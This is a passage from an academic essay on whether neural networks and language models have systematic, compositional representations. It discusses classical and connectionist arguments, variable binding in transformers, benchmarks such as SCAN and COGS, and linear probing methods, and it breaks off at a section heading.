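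Smolensky also argued that constituents vary with their context. In an example that Lormand discusses, a connectionist network represents a cup with coffee by activating units for features such as "upright container", "hot liquid" and "burnt odour". Subtracting the units for an empty cup leaves a representation of coffee only as it is in a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a representation of burnt-smelling granules, and with a coffee tree, one of brown beans hanging in mid-air. On Smolensky's account, these patterns share only a family resemblance, so the network has constituents only approximately.

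Lormand's conclusion that Smolensky's vectors have symbolic parts concerns this example. He thinks Smolensky misdescribed what the patterns mean. On his reading, the units left after subtracting the cup represent a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, and would do so in any context. A system that treated the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same kind of stuff would need another symbol covering all three, which could well be an ordinary symbol for coffee. This seems a good objection to the example, but it doesn't affect the argument from imperfect unbinding, in which the same filler has the same vector everywhere and the approximation comes from the overlap between roles.

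Even if neural networks do implement a classical account of how parts combine, that might settle less than it appears to. Chalmers points out that we could still need a different theory for perception, memory, motor control and much else.

### Graded variable binding in transformers

Classical systems use variables to combine parts. A rule such as "if x ate y, then x is no longer hungry" applies to any x, and the system binds x to a particular value, such as the octopus, when it uses the rule. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, observe that variable binding and constituent structure are built into classical architectures but not into standard deep networks. They ask whether today's networks imitate compositional behaviour with useful but imperfect shortcuts or achieve it by non-classical means.

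The philosopher Raphaël Millière defended the second answer for transformers in a talk at the Australian National University. He argues that they perform content-independent computations on representations with constituent structure, without merely implementing a classical architecture. He says they have "fuzzy variable binding", which attention makes possible, instead of classical binding.

Attention is a plausible mechanism for this. To update a token's vector, an attention head compares it with each token the model has read so far and gives each one a score. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then copies over a weighted average of information from those tokens. Suppose a head that fetches the eater puts a weight of 0.95 on "octopus" and 0.05 on "fish". If the octopus is coded as 3 and the fish as 1, the head copies 2.9, whereas the variable for the eater in a computer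 program would contain exactly 3. The mechanism resembles a variable if the weights depend on the tokens' roles and not on which animals they name, because the same head can then fetch any eater.

Graded values alone don't make a system non-classical. The voltages in a digital computer vary too, but its circuits push each one back towards a standard level, so small variations don't affect the result. If later layers of a transformer similarly correct the 2.9 to 3, attention looks like a slightly noisy implementation of ordinary binding. But if the leftover bit of fish influences the output, for example by making the model more likely to confuse the two animals, then the classical description leaves out part of how the model works, and Millière's claim is much stronger. Researchers can test for this by changing the strength of a binding inside a model and checking whether the output changes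 gradually.

### What an inspection of a language model should find

Suppose a model has read "The octopus ate the fish." and researchers examine its vector at the full stop. On the distributed view, the vector need not have a group of units reserved for the octopus, and damage to almost any group should slightly distort the representation of every word. Yet one fixed set of weights should recover the eater from the vector, and another should recover what was eaten. Both sets should also work for nouns that the researchers left out when estimating the weights, because the rule that binds a noun to its role is the same for every noun.

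The vectors should also differ from each other in regular ways. In the slanted letter code, changing the first letter from B to C adds [0.8, 0.6], whether the second letter is A or B. Replacing the octopus with a shark should also add the same vector to the model's representation, whatever the shark eats. This pattern remains after multiplying by a matrix W and adding a shift b. But a model with an unrelated vector for every pairing of a noun with a role would show it too, since it also adds up separate contributions.

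To rule out that alternative, researchers have to compare the same noun in different roles. In the letter example, changing the first letter from B to C adds [0.8, 0.6]. Changing the second letter from B to C adds the same vector after a quarter turn, [−0.6, 0.8], and the same quarter turn relates the two positions for every other change of letter. If a model has such a rule for nouns, researchers can work out the code for a noun as the thing eaten after seeing it only as the eater. Russin and colleagues describe a similar test for people, proposed by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which checks whether speakers who learn a new name in one sentence understand it in others.

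The rival readings predict different departures from these patterns. If the model implements a symbol system exactly, the departures should be noise that doesn't affect its output. If limitivism is right, they should affect the output and grow when a sentence has many constituents or when roles overlap. If eliminativism is right, the effect of replacing the octopus should depend so heavily on the rest of the sentence that no single rule for combining fillers with roles fits well.

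Researchers also have to show that the model uses the mixed vector. When a transformer answers a question about the eater, an attention head might read the vector at "octopus" instead of the one at the full stop. The transformer would then be more like Lormand's clerks, who return to the words before they reason, than like Chalmers's network, which never returns to them.

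## The scheme-relative view: systematicity depends on how a domain is carved up

Classical and distributed theorists disagree about how a system handles the variants of a sentence, but they mostly take for granted which sentences are variants of each other. Cummins examined that assumption in a 1996 paper. He defines a sentence's variants as the sentences we get by rearranging its constituents or, in a stronger version, by replacing them with others of the same grammatical category. Johnson's *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* adapts this definition. Under it, we have to decide what a sentence's constituents are before we can list its variants.

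The number twelve, for example, can be divided up in several ways. In decimal notation, its constituents are 1 and 2, and swapping them gives 21. In binary it is 1100, and swapping the two halves gives 0011, which is three. As a product of primes it is 2² × 3¹, and swapping the exponents gives 2¹ × 3², which is 18. Anyone who can think about twelve can presumably also think about 21, three and 18, so each way of dividing up twelve supports a true claim that thought about numbers is systematic. But it would be implausible to conclude that a thought about twelve contains decimal digits, binary digits and exponents.

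Dividing sentences into parts seems less arbitrary, because grammar gives good reasons to treat "the octopus" as a unit. Cummins therefore called the systematicity of language "relatively unproblematic". But grammar shows only how sentences divide, and the classical argument requires thoughts to divide in the same places.

### Complete schemes

In *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain*, Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (1999) argue that any complete scheme of representation, classical or not, can explain systematicity. A scheme is complete for a domain if it has a representation for everything in the domain. A complete scheme for sentences about one animal eating another has a representation for "the octopus ate the fish" and one for "the fish ate the octopus", whatever those representations look like. The argument applies to strings of symbols, tensor products and a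 table with an unrelated code for each sentence.

Blackmon and colleagues expect Fodor, Pylyshyn and McLaughlin to object that non-classical schemes meet the condition only in an unprincipled way, since nothing requires a table with the first entry to have the second. Blackmon and colleagues reply that this objection moves the debate to less empirical ground. They have a point, because a list of what a mind can think can't help us choose between two schemes that both cover the domain completely.

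Even so, nobody could store English as a table, so a complete scheme for it has to build its representations by general rules, which could produce either strings or vectors.

People also don't acquire a domain all at once. If they pass Evans's test by understanding a new name in other sentences after learning it in one, they gain a whole series of thoughts together, while a table could gain one entry at a time. Two schemes that are indistinguishable when complete might therefore grow differently, and how they grow is an empirical question.

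### Encoding a structure and sharing it

Blackmon and colleagues also argue that classicists can press the charge of unprincipledness only by accepting representational pluralism, the view that the mind has several kinds of representation. Yates's (2012) review of Cummins's book *The World in the Head* summarises the reasoning from a longer version published in 2001. Classicists explain the systematicity of language by supposing that thoughts share the structure of sentences. But visual imagination is systematic too. Anyone who can picture a cup to the left of a jug can presumably picture the jug to the left of the cup. Visual imagination doesn't have the structure of propositional thought, so by the same reasoning classicists should posit a different kind of representation for images, and another for every other domain with its own structure.

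Blackmon and colleagues prefer monism, the view that one kind of representation is enough. They think one kind can cover all these domains if it encodes their structures without sharing them. A representation shares a structure if its own parts stand in corresponding relations, and it encodes a structure if some procedure can recover the structure from it. The written sentence "Mary loves John" shares the structure of the sentence it stands for, and a tensor product encodes it. A drawing of the cup and the jug shares the spatial structure of the scene. The list "cup: 2, jug: 5" only encodes that structure. Someone could redraw the scene from the list, but the order of the entries doesn't matter, so "jug: 5, cup: 2" would serve equally well.

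A representation can share the structure of one domain and only encode the structure of another. The sentence "the cup is to the left of the jug" has the structure of a proposition, but it only encodes the arrangement of the objects. A classicist who thinks that visual imagination uses sentence-like symbols therefore accepts encoded structure for images and needs a reason to reject it for sentences.

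Yates thinks the appeal to encoding fails. If Smolensky's architecture is systematic because it is causally sensitive to the structure that its vectors encode, then it implements a classical parser (a program that analyses the structure of sentences). But Smolensky accepted that the encoded structure doesn't causally explain how one of his representations leads to another. Yates adds that if an architecture is allowed to recover encoded structure before using it, a language of thought can do the same for images, so classicists can be monists too.

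His point about monism seems right, and it removes most of the burden that Blackmon and colleagues wanted to place on classicists. The claim about implementation is less secure, because a process can respond to encoded structure without recovering any classical parts, as Chalmers's second network did with its compressed sentences. Whether such systems implement a classical parser depends on what it takes for a part to be present, and Lormand disagreed with Fodor and McLaughlin about that.

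### Davis's reply

Cummins also accused Fodor of begging the question. If the systematic variants of a thought are whatever results from permuting its constituents, then the claim that thought is systematic already assumes that thoughts have constituents, which is what Fodor was supposed to prove.

Davis (2005), in *On begging the systematicity question*, denies that the systematicity argument is circular or that it illegitimately projects the structure of sentences onto thoughts. In his view, the evidence doesn't presuppose that thoughts have structure. We can use sentences merely to pick out thoughts. For example, "Anyone who can think what 'Mary loves John' expresses can think what 'John loves Mary' expresses" connects two thoughts without assigning parts to either. This claim could be false, since we can describe a mind with one capacity and not the other, so it needs an explanation.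 Shared constituents are one candidate. Davis accepts that connectionist explanations are therefore also possible, but thinks they are likely to be ad hoc.

Davis is probably right about the circularity. The pairing of the two thoughts is a fact about people that we can establish before we have any theory of what thoughts are made of. But the neutral statement still relies on sentences to choose which thoughts to pair. Decimal notation pairs 12 with 21 just as reliably, and that doesn't show that the mind represents numbers as digits. To infer that thoughts have the constituents of sentences, we would need evidence that people gain and lose capacities together when the capacities are grouped by grammar, and not when they are grouped in other ways. That evidence might come from cases where someone gains or loses some capacities and not others, but it can't come from lists of capacities that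 everyone has.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists had a similar dispute about whether mental images have a picture-like format or consist of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argues that behaviour alone can't settle the dispute. An experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

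Anderson divides a model of the mind into three processes:

1. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation I.
2. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another.
3. Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response.

Suppose a rival model represents things in another format. Let f convert each of the original model's representations into one of the rival's, and let f⁻¹ convert it back. The rival's encoding process has to produce f(I) whenever the original's produces I. We can then give the rival a transformation T* = f·T·f⁻¹, which converts a representation to the original format, applies T and converts the result back to the rival's format. Its decoding process is D* = D·f⁻¹. The rival then passes through a state corresponding to each state of the original and gives the same response to every stimulus.

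The octopus code is an example. If the original format is [3, 1] and T swaps the two numbers, the result is [1, 3]. If f takes sums and differences, the rival format starts with [4, 2]. T* converts this back to [3, 1], swaps the numbers to get [1, 3], and converts that to [4, −2]. Flipping the sign of the second number gives the same result in one step. Anderson stresses that T* need not follow the roundabout steps in its definition, because the definition shows only that some suitable process exists.

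Anderson's own example comes from experiments in which Cooper and Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People generally take longer to answer the further they have to rotate an object mentally. An imagery model can explain this with a grid of 1s and 0s that turns in small steps until the letter is upright. Anderson's propositional model describes the letter as a list of strokes, with their lengths, end points and angles to the letter's axis, and can change those angles in equally small steps.

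Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that a propositional model gives no reason for gradual rotation. They argued that in such a model, turning a letter 180 degrees should be especially easy, because "left" becomes "right" and "up" becomes "down". Anderson replied that a computer takes no longer to turn a grid by 180 degrees than by one degree. Gradual rotation is therefore an additional assumption in both models.

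The proof requires that f never convert two different representations into the same one. A code that only adds up word vectors violates this condition, and no later process could tell the two octopus sentences apart. Behaviour can therefore rule out formats that lose a distinction the system makes. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, criticises Anderson for assuming that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This matters if the rivals keep different information. A drawing of the cup and the jug fixes the distance between them, while "the cup is to the left of the jug" does not. Anderson responds by using a complete propositional description, which he assumes can hold everything in a picture.

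### A lookup process and a rule process

A small question-answering system shows how far the tradeoff between format and process can go. It takes sentences of the form "the X ate the Y", where X and Y can each be octopus, fish or crab, and outputs the animal that was eaten. There are nine such sentences, since X and Y can be the same animal.

The lookup process numbers the sentences from 1 to 9 in no particular order and stores an answer beside each number. If "the fish ate the crab" is number 6, the process represents it internally as 6, and entry 6 contains "crab". The rule process represents the same sentence as the pair (fish, crab) and returns the second member. The two processes give the same answer for each of the nine sentences.

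| | Lookup process | Rule process |
|---|---|---|
| State for "the fish ate the crab" | 6 | (fish, crab) |
| How it answers | Reads entry 6 | Returns the second member |
| What it needs for a fourth animal | Seven new entries | One new code |
| Effect of losing one stored item | Losing entry 6 spoils one answer | Losing the code for the fish spoils three |

The differences appear when the system changes. Suppose it first encounters a shark in "the shark ate the fish" and must then answer a question about "the crab ate the shark". The rule process needs only its new code for the shark, but the lookup process fails because it has no entry for the shark as the one eaten.

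A defender of the lookup model can add a helper that writes all seven entries whenever a new animal appears, so that the two systems behave alike again. But to write the correct entries, the helper has to treat the eater and the eaten as separate places that any animal can fill. The structure that was missing from the internal states is now in the process that builds the table. A researcher who examined only the system's states while it answers questions would find nine unrelated codes and miss this structure.

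### Pylyshyn's reply

Pylyshyn published a reply to Anderson in 1979. Both held that psychologists should analyse representations and processes as pairs, and Anderson quotes Pylyshyn's own statement of this view. They disagreed about whether it leaves the format of mental representations undetermined. In *Chomsky and Representational Realism*, Pylyshyn recalls that he and others in his field took claims about mental rules as empirical hypotheses about what was really inside the head. He thinks the question isn't inherently indeterminate just because the evidence is compatible with some rival hypothesis that nobody has formulated.

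Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same program. The lookup and rule processes are only weakly equivalent. To tell such programs apart, we need indirect evidence about the states between input and output. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn thought the main kind was "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much harder some inputs are to process than others.

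If the lookup process searches its entries from the top, it should take longer to reach entry 9 than entry 1, while the rule process should take equally long for every sentence. A defender of the table could reply that the process jumps straight to the right entry. Anderson similarly matches reaction times by supposing that the rival model can perform its extra conversions quickly enough. He considers this legitimate because psychologists know too little about the speed of the brain's basic operations to rule it out.

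Such replies are easy to make only if theorists can choose new speeds for each experiment. If the same operations, at the same speeds, have to account for many tasks, a mimicking model soon needs implausible adjustments. In Anderson's own example, some experiments suggested that people match shapes equally fast however complex the shapes are, but match verbal material more slowly as it gets more complex. To reproduce this with a single format, we would have to suppose that the mind doesn't use its faster method when it matches words, which Anderson calls "outrageously inefficient".

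Here Pylyshyn's position looks stronger than Anderson's main conclusion. Parsimony favours a single propositional format with one set of laws, but efficiency favours several formats. Anderson compares the mind with INTERLISP, a programming language that had lists for symbolic structures, arrays for picture-like data and strings for sequences. A program could store an array as a list, but it would run much more slowly. By analogy, he finds it plausible that the mind has three codes, for spatial, verbal and abstract information. This would make representational pluralism less of a problem for classicists than Blackmon and colleagues suggest. But Anderson thinks this kind of evidence can at best show how many formats there are, and that identifying them would take decisive physiological data, which he considered unlikely.

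### Structure that the researcher did not name

Language models remove the practical obstacle that Anderson described. Researchers can record every number in every layer, alter any of them, and run the model again on the same input. The mimicry proof doesn't apply to this kind of evidence, because it concerns models that behave the same way, whatever their internal states. Recording the states of the lookup and rule processes would show that one contains a number and the other a pair.

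But the numbers in a vector aren't labeled. A researcher who looks at [4, 2] has to propose that half the sum represents the eater before finding the eater there. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. According to *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, the philosophers Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue that identifying the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that carries the content, depends on first assigning a content. Experimenters choose a variable, such as a feature of the stimulus, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. The reply accepts that they have to look for some such variable.

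A successful search may merely return the researcher's own categories. If the tests can do enough calculation of their own, a system that represents numbers accurately would pass tests for both decimal and binary digits, whichever format it used. The mathematical version of this worry is that, without limits on the alignment map, researchers can align any algorithm with almost any network.

English verbs illustrate what a fixed vocabulary of categories could miss. Johnson points out that we can say "I drenched the flowers with water" but not "I drenched water onto the flowers", whereas we can say "I threw water onto the flowers" but not "I threw the flowers with water". A common explanation is that "drench" specifies the flowers' final state, while "throw" specifies how the water reached them. Suppose a language model handles all four sentences correctly and a researcher searches its vectors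 for verbs, subjects and objects. The search may well succeed, but it would reveal nothing about the distinction that determines which sentences are acceptable.

To avoid the scheme-relative objection, an interpretability method would have to find that distinction without being given the label "end state". It would work out from the model's states and processing which verbs the model groups together, and those groups would have to predict how the model treats verbs that weren't used to find them. Methods that learn their own scheme of roles are attempts at this. The prediction is necessary because a flexible enough method can find groups in any set of vectors, including groups that the model never uses.

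## What systematic behaviour reveals about internal format

According to Anderson's mimicry argument, a theorist can match any given set of responses with a rival format, as long as the processes can change too. Researchers who train neural networks aren't limited to a given set of responses, because they choose the training data. They can withhold some sentences, train a network on the rest, and test it on the withheld ones. The conclusions they can draw about its internal states depend on how the withheld sentences differ from the training sentences.

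### Hadley's three levels

In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley used this difference to define three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues apply to modern tests.

- A weakly systematic learner handles familiar words in new combinations, as long as it has met each word in the same position before. After "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can handle "Mary loves John", because it has met Mary as a subject and John as an object.
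- A quasi-systematic learner can also do this with embedded clauses, as in "Jim thinks that Mary loves John". The main sentence and the clause must both have familiar structures, and each word in the clause must have occurred in the same position in a simple sentence.
- A strongly systematic learner handles words in positions where it has never met them. Even if "hedgehog" has only ever been a subject, it understands "The baby liked the hedgehog".

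These levels correspond roughly to different formats. A network with an unrelated code for every whole sentence isn't even weakly systematic. One with unrelated vectors for Mary as subject and Mary as object can be weakly systematic, but it has no vector for a word in a new position. A network that combines any word with any role by a general rule can be strongly systematic. Strong systematicity is therefore evidence for a general rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule puts words into separate slots or mixes them in one vector, because both kinds of rule are equally general.

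### What the benchmarks withhold

Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018) has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping, and walking three times. In PCFG SET (Hupkes et al., 2020), the input is a series of operations on strings, such as reversing or repeating them, and the output is the resulting string. COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) pairs English sentences with logical formulas. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" describes an eating event with the hedgehog as its agent.

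Each benchmark has several splits, or ways of dividing the examples into a training set and a test set.

| Split | What training leaves out | Level tested, according to Vegner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | Commands chosen at random | Probably weak |
| SCAN, length | Commands with long action sequences | At least quasi |
| SCAN, jump or turn left | All longer commands with the chosen phrase, which occurs only on its own | Strong, without recursion |
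| PCFG SET, systematicity | Certain pairs of adjacent operations | Apparently weak |
| PCFG SET, productivity | Series of nine or more operations | At least quasi, sometimes strong |
| COGS, lexical | Certain words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" as an object | Strong |
| COGS, structural | Familiar phrases in new positions, and deeper nesting | Strong |

The "systematicity" split of PCFG SET is less demanding than its name suggests. Training leaves out certain pairs of operations, but the training and test sets have the same limits on length and nesting, so the network has probably seen each operation in most of the positions where the test uses it. SCAN's random split has a similar weakness. Even when 98% of the commands are left out of training, every test command without a conjunction also occurs in the training set, eight times on average.

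The COGS splits require strong systematicity, but the scores also depend on how the benchmark writes its formulas. COGS labels each noun and verb with its position in the sentence, counting from zero. The verb is number 2 in "A hedgehog ate the cake" but number 5 in "The pizza in the oven burned". If no training sentence has a phrase like "in the oven" inside its subject, a network might parse the second sentence correctly and still get the numbers wrong. A later version, ReCOGS, weakens the link between position and numbering and removes irrelevant symbols, without changing what the formulas mean. The same models do much better on its structural cases.

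Scores also depend on the variety of the training sentences. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) counts the rules that build each type of phrase, such as one rule for "a cat" and another for "a cat on a mat". COGS has many nouns but few such rules, so it gives a network little evidence that different kinds of noun phrase are interchangeable. When Moisio and colleagues added new kinds of noun phrase to the training data, transformers did better on the structural test. They conclude that it is premature to blame the transformer architecture for the poor scores.

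### A simpler network with a higher score

The networks that Lake and Baroni tested in 2018 read a command one word at a time and then produced actions one at a time, using each action as input for the next. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, removed this feedback. This often improved results on SCAN, even though it should make a network worse at anything that requires keeping track of its own output. On the turn-left split, two kinds of network scored 92% and 91% without feedback, compared with 81% and 59% with it.

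Bastings and colleagues attribute this to SCAN's simple grammar. A network can move a pointer along the command, translate it phrase by phrase and count the repetitions, without remembering what it has already produced. They tested this explanation by reversing the task, so that networks had to recover commands from actions. The same actions can then correspond to "walk and jump" or "jump after walk", and a network has to remember how it began the command to choose the right connecting word. On the reversed turn-left split, the networks without feedback scored 19% and 17%, compared with 44% and 56% for those with feedback.

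Vegner and colleagues cite this work as showing that good performance on SCAN requires neither structured representations nor systematicity. That seems right for the random split, where all of these networks scored 100%, and largely right for turn left. But the networks without feedback scored only 12% and 18% on the length split, and 3% and 1% on the jump split. Nothing in the jump split's training data indicates that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, whereas the action of turning left also occurs in the output of commands like "walk left". Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set raised the scores of the networks without feedback to 99%. The pointer strategy also needs some structure, since it treats all verbs alike, but much less than the commands have.

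### Three cases

Similar problems arise in psychology. To find out whether animals grasp the relation "same", researchers showed them two matching shapes and let them choose between another matching pair and a pair that didn't match. Many animals chose correctly, but Mike Young and colleagues found that some were only responding to how varied each set of items was. The test wasn't valid, because an animal could pass it without grasping the relation.

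Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases.

1. Nobody has shown that the test is valid. Neither success nor failure is then evidence about systematic representations.
2. The test is valid and the system passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would conclude that it has systematic representations. To confirm this, researchers have to look inside, and if they found a system that passed without such representations, it would meet the 1988 challenge.
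3. The test is valid and the system fails. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them.

The third case is ambiguous because a later component of a large model can spoil what an earlier one represents. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer encoded the variables it needed in its internal activity but still failed on unfamiliar problems.

In the second case, even perfect behaviour doesn't settle which representation a model uses. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, trained the small transformer T5-small to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training data had passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but none with both. The model got every test sentence exactly right, including those that combined the two. Cao and Wang still give behaviour at most 4%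 of the weight in deciding whether a model uses a particular representation, and give the rest to tests of its internal states.

### From the failures of 2018 to the models of 2026

Neural networks did badly on early tests. Lake and Baroni's best score on the jump split of SCAN in 2018 was 1.2%. On COGS in 2020, transformers scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training but only 16–35% on the generalisation tests, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Later methods achieved near-perfect scores on both benchmarks. But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that these methods either add training data or change the architecture drastically, in ways that nobody has shown to work at larger scale.

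In 2023 Lake and Baroni took a different approach, which they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained an ordinary transformer on many small artificial languages, in which nonsense words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat three times". Each training example is one string containing several phrases with their translations, followed by a new phrase to translate. The meanings differ between languages, so the network has to work them out from the examples in the string. In the tests, one colour word occurs only on its own in the examples, as "jump" does in SCAN, and the network has to use it in longer phrases. Lake and Baroni described one version of the network as perfectly systematic and claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

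Goodale and Mascarenhas retested that version on 100 randomly generated phrases, with every assignment of words to colours. It translated 51 correctly under every assignment, and 25 under none. It often failed on phrases of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own. "Surround" puts one disc on each side of another, and "after" reverses the order of the two parts, so the answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. In the same languages, the network could translate "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but the answer there is six blue discs, so a network that mixed up the order would still get it right.

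The network also did poorly on new rules. During training, every rule produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, and limited memory can't explain the failure at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas left rules of length four out of the training data, the new network couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although it had learned the rules for other lengths. A symbol system with one rule, "repeat n times", would have no such gap. The network behaves as if it had a separate rule for each number, each of which applies to many colours, so it can be fairly systematic about colours but much less so about numbers.

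*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that even a network that passed every test wouldn't refute the 1988 argument, since Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement compositional abilities. A training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict their main criticism, but meta-learning doesn't yet do that. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), which is sympathetic to the approach, concedes that a network trained to be compositional on one family of problems probably won't be compositional on very different ones.

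Language models trained on ordinary text do better than the early networks on some benchmarks and no better on others. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each benchmark, either to imitate correct answers or with rewards for correct final outputs. Depending on the model and method, they scored 81–84% on COGS, 69–79% on SCAN's turn-left split and 12–23% on its length split. Rewarding correct outputs helped, but usually by only a few points. Models trained by imitation often erred by reproducing patterns common in the training data.

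Llama and Qwen score far higher on COGS than models did in 2020. But both did worse on the turn-left test than the networks without feedback did in 2018, and about the same on the length test. Both are much more capable in general than those networks, so a turn-left score is weak evidence of how much linguistic structure a system represents.

These two models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4, a much larger model, got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that was in 2023. A deeper problem is that researchers usually don't know what was in a large model's training data, so they can't tell which combinations are new to it. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbar and colleagues in which pretrained language models had no trouble with the COGS test on phrases like "the pizza in the oven". The ordinary text those models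 were trained on already contained such phrases as subjects, so their success isn't evidence of strong systematicity.

### Structured vectors without new combinations

A model can have structured vectors and still fail on new combinations, just as a mechanism with little structure can produce systematic outputs. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 system that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

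Suppose "man" is [1, 1], "woman" is [1, 3] and "king" is [4, 1]. Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives [4, 3], which is where "queen" should be. But word2vec is a lookup table with a separate entry for each word. If "queen" never occurs in the training text, training leaves its vector at its random starting point, which might be [0, 2]. Someone looking at the other vectors could work out where "queen" belongs, but no part of word2vec does this calculation.

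Networks trained on tasks like COGS might have a similar limitation. They might have well-structured vectors for every word-role pairing that occurred in training, but no usable vector for "hedgehog" as an object if the word appeared only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and they note that later work has questioned how well the word2vec arithmetic holds. Their own test on new pairings doesn't rule this possibility out, because they withheld the pairings from the analysis, not from the network's training.

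Word2vec's vectors are regularly arranged, but it has no rule for producing the missing one, whereas the lookup process whose helper wrote new entries for each animal had a general rule for extending its codes even though they were unrelated. To predict how a system will handle new combinations, researchers need to know both how its vectors are arranged and how it produces them.

### The classical reply

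A classicist can accept that any single test is inconclusive and still argue that broad, lawful success makes unstructured mechanisms implausible, which Russin and colleagues describe as an inference to the best explanation. Evans's test with new names can supply the evidence. Evans applied it to a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker who knows the 20 words and how to combine them understands the same 100 sentences as one who has learned each sentence's meaning separately, but only the first can pass the test. If a speaker passes it for one new word after another, it soon becomes very hard to defend the theory that they store whole sentences.

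Goodale and Mascarenhas add that symbol systems are systematic by default, because a system with gaps, such as one that allows "John" only before a verb, needs an extra rule and so is less simple. A network needs something more to make it systematic.

The argument against stored sentences is strong, and learning speed offers further evidence. Vegner and colleagues expect the number of examples a learner needs to grow in proportion to the number of concepts if the learner is systematic, and exponentially if it is not. Researchers can measure this without looking inside a network. In 2023, Okawa and colleagues made a similar measurement on image-generating diffusion models. The number of training steps needed to learn a new concept grew exponentially with its distance from familiar ones, which suggests that those models were not systematic learners.

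The argument is weaker against mechanisms that mix general rules with shortcuts. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 on Manhattan taxi journeys. It predicted the next turn very well but had learned road connections that don't exist, and when it had to make detours, the proportion of valid routes fell sharply. A classicist can say that its success wasn't broad enough to begin with. But nobody knew that before trying the detours, and there are many more kinds of unfamiliar case to test in a language model than in a model of a street map.

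Even if a model passed every test of systematic behaviour, that wouldn't show that its representations are classical. Evans's test is evidence that a model has a general rule for combining names with predicates, but not that the names are separately present when it uses the rule. Chalmers's network generalised without extracting the words, so generalising doesn't always require separate parts. Simplicity doesn't settle the question either, since a tensor product scheme also needs only one rule.

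Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, think that whether a model has symbolic concepts depends on what it does and why, regardless of whether it stores vectors or explicit symbols. On this view, a difference between slots and mixed vectors matters only if it affects what the system does. But they still require that removing a concept from a model's internal representation should affect just the decisions that depend on it, and responses to ordinary inputs can't show this. They trained image models to classify shapes by features such as layout and outline. The models passed the tests of whether concepts matched visible features, could be reused and could be removed separately. The tests of whether the concepts caused the models' decisions were inconclusive, and Lovering and Pavlick think that resolving them will take better methods for analysing internal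 states.

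## What a probe can show about format

A network's behaviour doesn't settle which format it uses, so researchers also examine its internal vectors, often with a probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a standard probing experiment to look for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018.

1. Collect vectors. They ran ELMo on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. For each word they kept the vector of 1,024 numbers from ELMo's first layer.
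2. Label them. The Treebank's annotators had already given each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".
3. Train a classifier. A linear probe has a set of weights for each tag. It multiplies each number in the vector by its weight, adds up the results and picks the tag with the highest total. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves ELMo unchanged.
4. Test the probe on sentences outside its training set. It tagged 97.2% of the words correctly.
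5. Compare with a control. Hewitt and Liang retrained the probe on random tags, and it scored 71.2%.

The control is necessary because a probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" for the vector for "walk", regardless of the word's role in the sentence. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. Since nothing about English predicts these tags, the probe can only memorise them. The gap between the two scores, here 26 points, is the probe's selectivity.

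### Readable and used

A high probe score shows that some set of weights can extract the property from ELMo's vectors. But ELMo never receives the probe's output, and its own later layers may have quite different weights.

In the octopus code, "the octopus ate the fish" is [4, 2] and "the fish ate the octopus" is [4, −2]. A linear probe correctly identifies the eater in both. But if the next layer uses only the first number, which is 4 in both cases, the rest of the system treats the two sentences alike.

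*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an article about a probe for syntax trees, explains that researchers want to know whether a model has learned some phenomenon, but a probe can show only whether the model encodes it in a way that particular probe can extract.

### The dispute over powerful probes

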